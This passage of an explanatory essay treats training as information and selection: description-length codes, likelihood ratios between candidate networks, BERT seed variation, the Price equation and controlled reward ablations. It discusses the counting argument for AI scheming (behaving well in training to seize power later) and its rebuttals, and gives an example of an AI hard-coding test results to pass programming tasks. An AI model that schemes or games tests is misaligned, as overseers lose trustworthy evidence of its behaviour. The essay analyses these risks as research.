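The other approach measures what the model has learned rather than the training signal. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a specified code. A two-part code first describes a model and then uses it to describe the data. For example, 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits without a model. If a model predicts each label with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, the labels take only 469 bits. The model shortens the total description if its own description takes fewer than the 531 bits it saves.

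Neural networks do badly on this test if their weights are written out in full. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier reported that the 60,000 training labels of the digit dataset MNIST take about 199,000 bits to encode without a model, while the weights of a good classifier take more than 8 million.

Blier and Ollivier showed that a prequential code avoids this problem. The sender and the receiver both have the images, the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first few labels using the untrained network's predictions. Both then train their copies on those labels, and the sender uses the improved predictions to encode the next few. The total length is

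L = −Σ log₂ (probability given to each label before training on it)

If the network gives three successive labels probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, they take about 5 bits in total (3.3, 1.3 and 0.3). The sender doesn't send the weights, because the receiver can recreate them. This code needed about 4,000 bits for the MNIST labels. For the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 it needed about 45,000 bits, compared with 166,000 without a model.

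Thinking Machines uses the same idea to estimate how much information an adapter must store in supervised learning. The total loss during the first pass through a dataset is an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it, and a language model's loss is typically about 1 bit per token. The company notes that this overestimates what a model needs to generalise, because it doesn't have to remember every example.

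*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures memory more directly by training adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information, none of which the frozen model can already contain, because the tokens are random. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 200 bits, the adapter has memorised the other 504.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect description length with the local learning coefficient λ, which says how fast the volume of near-equally good weight settings shrinks as one tightens the allowed loss. They divide the possible models into groups that behave almost identically, and give each group a code of length

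log (volume of all weight settings / volume of settings in the group)

With n training examples, the best tolerance for "almost identically" is proportional to 1/n, because a finer division would draw distinctions that the data can't support. Doubling n therefore halves the tolerance, which costs about λ more bits. If λ is 1,000, going from one million examples to two million adds about 1,000 bits. For large n, the total cost beyond the best possible code for the data is

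λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where m comes from the logarithmic factor that some minima have. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights matches their true distribution exactly, which is unlikely for real text.

They then tested whether λ predicts how far a real network can be compressed. They took language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training, and compressed each one until its loss had risen by a chosen amount. Models with a higher estimated λ could generally be compressed less. The relation was closest for quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Over much of training, the number of bits a model needed rose linearly with the estimate of λ.

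Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so compression is useful evidence as an independent check on the estimates. But it doesn't give a definite number of bits for each model, because the result depends on the allowed rise in loss and the compression method.

### Every code contains a weighting

A code seems to involve no probabilities, but Kraft's inequality shows that it does. Suppose no message in the code is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a message ends. If the messages have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, in bits, then

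2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + … ≤ 1

Suppose there are four models, A to D, with the messages 0, 10, 110 and 111. The sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so a fifth message can't be added. The four models can't all have one-bit messages, because the sum would be 2.

These four fractions are a reference distribution, and the length of each message is the number of bits of selection for that model. Swapping the messages for A and D reduces D from 3 bits to 1. Storing every weight as a plain 16-bit number also implies a reference distribution, in which every pattern of bits has equal probability. The code that Urdshals and colleagues use gives each group of models a probability equal to its share of weight space, so it is the volume measure with a uniform reference. In a prequential code, the candidates are all possible sequences of labels, and the untrained network and its training program determine the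 probability of each.

General programming languages limit this freedom somewhat, because the shortest programs for the same object in two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator between them. But a translator can easily take thousands of bits, which is more than a 208-bit update contains.

Mutual information also depends on a distribution. Thinking Machines writes that the bits from the reward identify which of a set of possible reward functions the learner faces. If there are only two possibilities, a million attempts can provide at most 1 bit in total. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) derives an exact figure for an idealised agent, assuming that all possible environments are equally likely. If the environment has n states and the agent can take m actions in each, its optimal policy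 contains n log m bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. If only two environments were possible, the policy could contain at most 1 bit of information about the environment.

Upper limits can avoid this dependence by using the largest value possible under any distribution. A pass/fail mark carries at most 1 bit, whatever the success rate. If we fix the starting model, the problems and the random seeds, b marks can lead to at most 2^b different final models. Ten marks can therefore lead to at most 1,024 models, so they aren't enough to reliably identify the right one among 2,000 alternatives.

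The amount of information in the marks limits how many models they can choose between, but not how rare the chosen model is. For example, a training program could load one of two finished networks depending on a single mark. The chance of getting either network by random initialisation might be 1 in 2^(1 billion), which corresponds to a billion bits, but the mark would still have supplied only 1 bit.

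The limits also don't show what training used the bits for. A 208-bit update almost certainly can't make a model reproduce a random sequence of 704 bits, so a developer can rule out that kind of memorisation. But the update could encode any change that takes fewer than 208 bits to specify to the starting model, and a very short instruction can have a large effect, as with the "Okay" cue.

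## How strongly training selects for a particular trait

The estimate of 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M measures how rare the whole network is, not whether training favoured a particular trait, such as honesty over flattery. To find that out, we can compare how well two candidate networks that differ in the trait fit the training data.

Candidate H corrects users who are mistaken, and candidate F agrees with whatever users believe. The likelihood of a candidate is the probability that it gives to the answers in the training data, and the likelihood ratio is one candidate's likelihood divided by the other's. By Bayes' rule,

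odds of H against F after training = odds before training × likelihood ratio

If users are right in every training example, H and F give the same answers, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its log is 0 bits. A million more examples of this kind would leave it at 0. Both may be extremely rare among random networks, but the data don't favor either one.

Suppose the training data also includes examples in which the user is mistaken and the target answer is a correction. If H gives each correction a probability of 0.9 and F gives it 0.3, each example multiplies the odds in favour of H by 3, which is 1.58 bits. If F was initially 1,000 times as likely as H, seven examples multiply the odds by 2,187 and make H about twice as likely as F.

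We can do this calculation without a full candidate set. If we add a million other networks, the shares of H and F shrink by the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same. We still need the odds before training. People may disagree about those, but they can agree that the seven examples supply 11.1 bits.

For a model that learns to predict tokens, the loss is minus the log of the probability it gives to the correct token, so the evidence is the difference in total loss. A difference of 0.001 nats per token over a billion tokens adds up to a million nats, or 1.4 million bits. A tiny but consistent difference in training loss can therefore outweigh almost any starting odds.

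The likelihood ratio measures what the data favour, but training may not follow it, because gradient descent doesn't calculate these odds. Mingard and colleagues found that the two roughly agree, but only in small classifiers with clean labels.

### Networks that agree on the test and differ elsewhere

Real training runs can produce different networks that fit the training data almost equally well. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT is an early language model that is very small by today's standards. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT.

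On new examples from the same source, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of networks agreed on 93.1% of labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the networks relied on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. On examples like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%.

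McCoy and colleagues think the loss has many local minima that training is about equally likely to reach, so small chance differences in training determine which one a network ends up in. A developer who wants the network that scored 66% can find it by testing all 100 networks, which amounts to 6.6 bits of selection, but only if the test includes such examples.

Some untested traits hardly varied across the 100 runs. "The student was stopped by the doctor" doesn't imply "The student stopped the doctor", but no network got more than 4% of such examples right. This training recipe evidently produces that failure reliably. We can't tell whether the fine-tuning data or BERT's pretrained weights caused it, because every run shared both.

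BERT dates from 2018, but later work supports the main finding. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and others, who found that networks that had learned some syntax and networks that matched words lay in separate basins of the loss. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 percentage points, but he attributed only 0.21 points to real differences between networks. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. A more extreme case is the 2026 study of certified robustness, which found a gap of 83 points across ten seeds.

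### What "selects for" could mean

People often argue that if training selects hard enough for human approval, it will produce an AI that cares about human approval. Turner objects that nobody has defined "hard enough". He thinks anyone who tries will end up describing how training changes the network, and should have reasoned about that from the start.

Turner also points out that training selects equally strongly for every criterion that would have given the same feedback. For example, it selects as strongly for "approval until next year, then something else" as it does for approval. Turner finds it reasonable to reply that the first criterion is more complex. That reply is a claim about which networks gradient descent tends to find, so it belongs in the odds before training, not in the evidence.

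His best-known example is a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but little about animals. The gunsmith reasons that a wolf with a sniper rifle would be far fitter than other wolves, so wolves will eventually evolve rifles. The fitness advantage is real, but no series of mutations leads to a rifle.

Gradient descent can only reinforce behaviour that occurs during training. Suppose an AI that plays a computer game could get a million points by exploiting a glitch that requires 300 precise actions in a row. Even if it had a 50% chance of getting each action right, it would find the glitch only once in 2³⁰⁰ attempts on average, so training would almost certainly never reinforce it. The claim that training selects for maximum reward is therefore often false, even of behaviour during training.

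Someone in the same discussion suggested that we don't need to know the mechanism if we can see the trait vary. Wolves don't vary in whether they have rifles, but McCoy and colleagues' networks did vary in how they handled word order, so gradient descent can clearly produce both kinds of network. However, training can respond only to what a network does in training. Similarly, someone hiring a dog-sitter can reject a candidate who steals during the interview, but this helps to keep out people who would steal in private only to the extent that they also steal during interviews.

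Another participant replied that AIs trained to score well at Atari games usually still score well from new starting positions, and that training therefore makes reward-maximising behaviour much more common than it is among random networks. Turner agreed that this is probably true but thought it a weak claim. He gave a 2–5% chance that AIs make decisions mainly based on something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they value reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

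I find Turner's objections convincing against arguments that infer a motive directly from the reward. They are much weaker against a comparison such as the one between H and F, if the data separate the two and training can reach both.

In his report *Scheming AIs*, AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "selects for", using simplicity as an example. In the first, training selects only for reward, and a simple goal helps because it takes up fewer parameters, which leaves more for earning reward. In the second, training selects for simplicity as well as reward, so it can select a simpler goal even when the rewards are equal.

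On the reward-only reading, simplicity's effect is in the likelihood ratio, where we could in principle measure it as a difference in loss, while on the other reading it is in the odds before training. Carlsmith gives some evidence for such extra preferences. Networks sometimes reach zero training error but do badly on new data, then improve on the new data with further training. Something other than training error must distinguish the earlier network from the later one.

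Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argued to Carlsmith that the two readings are views of the same problem, because one can either fix the loss and ask which network training prefers, or fix that preference and ask which network has the lowest loss. Carlsmith isn't sure. He compares the problem to predicting which house someone will buy, and says he would focus on price if we knew the buyer cared a lot about it and had some other tastes we didn't understand.

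### The counting argument for scheming

These questions matter most for scheming, which means behaving well in training as a way to gain power later. Carlsmith sets out an argument that we should expect it:

1. To do well in training, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself.
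2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training is only a means to that goal.
3. So there are more possible schemers that do well in training than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer.

The second premise assumes that scheming would help an AI achieve its goal. Carlsmith grants this for the sake of argument but doubts the last step, which treats every individual model as equally likely. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't conclude that Bob ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican.

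Carlsmith warns that counting arguments tend to ignore how much selection training applies. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome this ratio. He says he made up the ratio, and mentions informally that a very large training run might have more than a million steps.

In this example, the 100 bits have to favour non-schemers over schemers, which is impossible if both behave identically on every training example. But if non-schemers do even slightly better, selection averaging 0.0001 bits per step would add up to 100 bits over a million steps. Carlsmith thinks they may well do better, since a schemer has to spend some of its computation on scheming.

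Carlsmith is persuaded by a vaguer version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out. He admits that this argument is unprincipled.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer that a parallel argument wrongly predicts that gradient descent will produce networks that merely memorise their training data. Trained networks usually generalise, even though far more functions memorise the data than generalise from it. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalise, whereas one that memorises can do anything on other inputs.

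In one experiment, networks learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. If every function from problems to sums counts equally, picking out the correct one takes about 1.43 billion bits, and the 992 examples supply only about 14,000 bits. The trained networks generalised, although this count implies that a network that has fitted the examples should do very badly on other problems.

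Belrose and Pope argue that networks of this kind can represent the bad functions, since poisoned networks do, and that poisoned networks can be close in parameter space to good ones.

Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument for scheming because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives three answers to Bertrand's question about chords. They also doubt that an AI has a goal separate from its behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and natural selection can't favour one aim over the other if all the dots are flies. In their view, there may be no further fact about which one the frog is aiming at. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

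### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings or programs instead of functions. A simple function corresponds to more parameter settings than a complicated one, because it leaves more of the network free to vary. Counting parameter settings or programs predicts that networks will generalise, but Hubinger and others argued that it may still predict scheming.

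A commenter on the essay argued that counting and simplicity are equivalent here. Suppose every program has 1,000 bits. If an honest program needs 950 particular bits and the rest can be anything, there are 2⁵⁰ versions of it. If a scheming program needs only 930 because its goal doesn't have to be specified, there are 2⁷⁰ versions. Saying that there are 2²⁰ times as many schemers is then the same as saying that scheming takes 20 fewer bits to specify. Carlsmith describes Hubinger's notion of simplicity similarly, as the length of the code for an algorithm.

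The figure of 930 is the doubtful part. Scheming may save 20 bits on the goal but need 40 more to work out when to behave well and when to stop. There would then be 2²⁰ times as many honest programs as scheming ones. The commenter replied that the argument concerns very capable AIs, which must already be able to plan and deceive, so a schemer needs no extra bits for those abilities. But having an ability is different from using it in every task, and the commenter agreed that deception takes more computation while a program runs.

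Belrose and Pope expect the inductive biases of real networks to work against scheming, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody can stop it. They also object that if "simple" means "short in a code that gives likely models short descriptions", then calling schemers simple only repeats that they are likely. Any description length depends in this way on how its code weights the models.

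Another commenter brought up CoinRun, a video game in which an AI learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the AI still went right. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. This fits the likelihood ratio well, because the ordinary episodes provide 0 bits of evidence for "get the coin" over "go right", while a small number of different episodes can distinguish the two goals. The AI apparently learned the intended goal, even though many strange goals also fitted the new episodes.

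The reply was that CoinRun agents are far too limited to scheme. For an AI that can scheme, moving the coin provides no evidence about its goal, because a schemer with any goal would go to the coin during training. This difference is why results about ordinary generalisation can't settle the question of scheming.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) returned to the dispute and compared choosing what to count to choosing a map projection, which can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any space one chose. The author replied that presumably very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs easily. The author still accepts that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how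 training works.

I think Belrose and Pope show that we shouldn't count functions. They don't show that a count of parameter settings would favour non-schemers. But the people who propose that count also have to show that more parameter settings produce schemers than non-schemers, and they can't infer this from the count of goals. In these exchanges they offered only illustrative numbers. So the odds before training remain unknown, and the training data may do little to change them.

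### When a task requires a trait

Some selection arguments avoid the problem by proving that no agent can do well without a certain trait. Wentworth (2021) proposed looking for results about the kinds of agents that selection will favour across a broad class of environments, in *Selection Theorems*. Nayebi (2026) proves several such results in *What Capable Agents Must Know*.

Nayebi reduces prediction to bets. An agent chooses between two opposite bets, and its regret is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If the better bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, then

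regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better bet wins 80% of the time, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w, so an agent with 3% regret picks the worse bet only 4% of the time.

Suppose two situations look the same when an agent must choose, but their histories call for opposite bets, and the right bet in each wins 80% of the time. An agent that doesn't remember which history it is in has to bet the same way in both. It picks the worse bet half the time on average, which gives it an average regret of 37.5%. Any agent with lower average regret must keep some information that distinguishes the two histories. This holds regardless of what the other candidate agents are and how we weight them.

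The result covers only distinctions that the bets test. If both bets win half the time, m and the regret are both 0 whatever the agent does. Nayebi also shows that agents with purely one-step goals don't need an accurate model of their world. A theorem of this kind doesn't apply to a trait that affects performance only outside the training tasks. It also assumes that the agent performs well, and doesn't show that gradient descent will produce such an agent.

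### Measuring selection by covariance

Biologists have a standard way to measure how much selection changes a trait. *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), which the geneticist George Price wrote around 1971, defines selection for any set of things that have amounts before and after a process. Selection occurs if the amounts afterwards depend on the trait in a non-random way. The definition covers someone choosing apples as well as animals leaving offspring, but it excludes choosing at random.

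Let x be the value of the trait for each member of a population, and let w be its fitness, meaning how much of it there is afterwards for each unit before. The full Price equation is

change in average x = Cov(w, x) / average w + average of (w × change in x) / average w

The covariance, Cov(w, x), is positive if members with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. The other term, transmission, covers changes between a member and its descendants. In Price's example, six chickens have 12 copies of a gene between them, 7 of them type G. The chickens with more copies of G have fewer offspring, so only 9 of the 18 copies that the six chickens pass on are G. The frequency of G falls from 58% to 50%. No copy changes type, so the whole fall comes from the covariance.

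In reinforcement learning, the population can be the answers a model might give. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are long. Half of the long answers and a sixth of the short ones flatter the user, so 30% of all answers are flattering. If training doubles the weight of every long answer and leaves the weight of short ones unchanged, the average fitness is 1.4 and the covariance between fitness and flattery is 0.08. The share of flattering answers therefore rises by 0.08/1.4, or 5.7 percentage points, to about 36%.

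In this example, training rewarded only length, and flattery rose because it is more common in long answers. Price gives a similar example of a prospector who picks rocks for their visible gold and so also collects the silver that occurs with it. A positive covariance therefore doesn't show that the reward favours the trait itself. To check, a developer can compare the fitness of flattering and non-flattering answers of the same length, which is equal in this example.

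Real training also changes the probability of answers it didn't sample. Reinforcing one flattering essay might make the model flatter people in poems too. Whether it does depends on how the network generalises, which the covariance within the sampled essays doesn't measure.

For gradient descent on a single network, how the Price equation divides the change in a trait between selection and transmission depends entirely on the population we choose. If the population is just that network, there is no variation, so the covariance is zero and all the change counts as transmission. If we imagine a cloud of networks around it, as Grimmer does, we can attribute the same change to selection instead. The equation is always true, so we can't use it to decide which description is right. But the change in the trait is the same in both, and a developer can measure it directly.

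### Following the causes of selection

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which uses a causal graph to explain why a trait succeeds, something a covariance doesn't show. The graph shows how the possible consequences of an AI's actions, such as getting a high reward, help the motive behind those actions keep its influence in deployment.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the example of an AI that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The cheating alone doesn't show whether the AI wants reward or has only learned this narrow habit. The difference matters because a more capable AI that wants reward would look for new ways to get it, whereas one with the narrow habit probably wouldn't.

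The model is useful for ruling out motives. A motive that makes an AI turn down easy reward should lose influence in training, whatever other motives are possible. A developer can then look for tests in which the remaining motives would lead to different actions.

However, it leaves out many of the particular ways motives can arise. It also leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which the follow-up says may be their main cause. Culture, as well as natural selection, strongly shapes human motives, and the follow-up predicts something similar for AIs once they can remember more and communicate with each other. In that case, even a perfect account of selection during training would miss much of what an AI ends up wanting.

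### Training with and without one part of the reward

The most direct way to test whether a reward produces a trait is to train models with and without the reward, keeping everything else the same. If 80% of runs with the reward produce a model that flatters, and 30% of runs without it do, then the reward raised the share by 50 percentage points. The odds rose from 3:7 to 4:1, a factor of 9.3, which we can also express as 3.2 bits. The comparison set is the runs without the reward, which the developer can actually carry out.

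The poisoned networks that Belrose and Pope discuss are close to an experiment of this kind. A network trained with the ordinary loss got 98.5% of test examples right. Adding a term that rewarded mistakes on separate data changed how the networks generalised. These networks reached near-perfect training accuracy but got less than 53% of test examples right, where guessing gives 50%.

One training run with a change to the recipe and one without are often too few to measure the change's effect. On McCoy and colleagues' examples with the subject and object swapped, accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across seeds, so the difference between two such runs would have a standard error of 24 points even if the change did nothing. With ten runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 7.6 points. Getting it down to 5 takes about 23 of each. Using the same seeds in both groups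 may reduce the standard error, but only if a seed has similar effects with and without the change.

The result also applies only to the training recipe the developer used. Removing a reward for politeness might have no effect on flattery if a reward for user satisfaction already produces it, but a large effect otherwise. The developer also has to measure the trait in situations where it would show. If a schemer behaves well on every test, runs with and without some reward can get the same scores while differing in how often they produce schemers.
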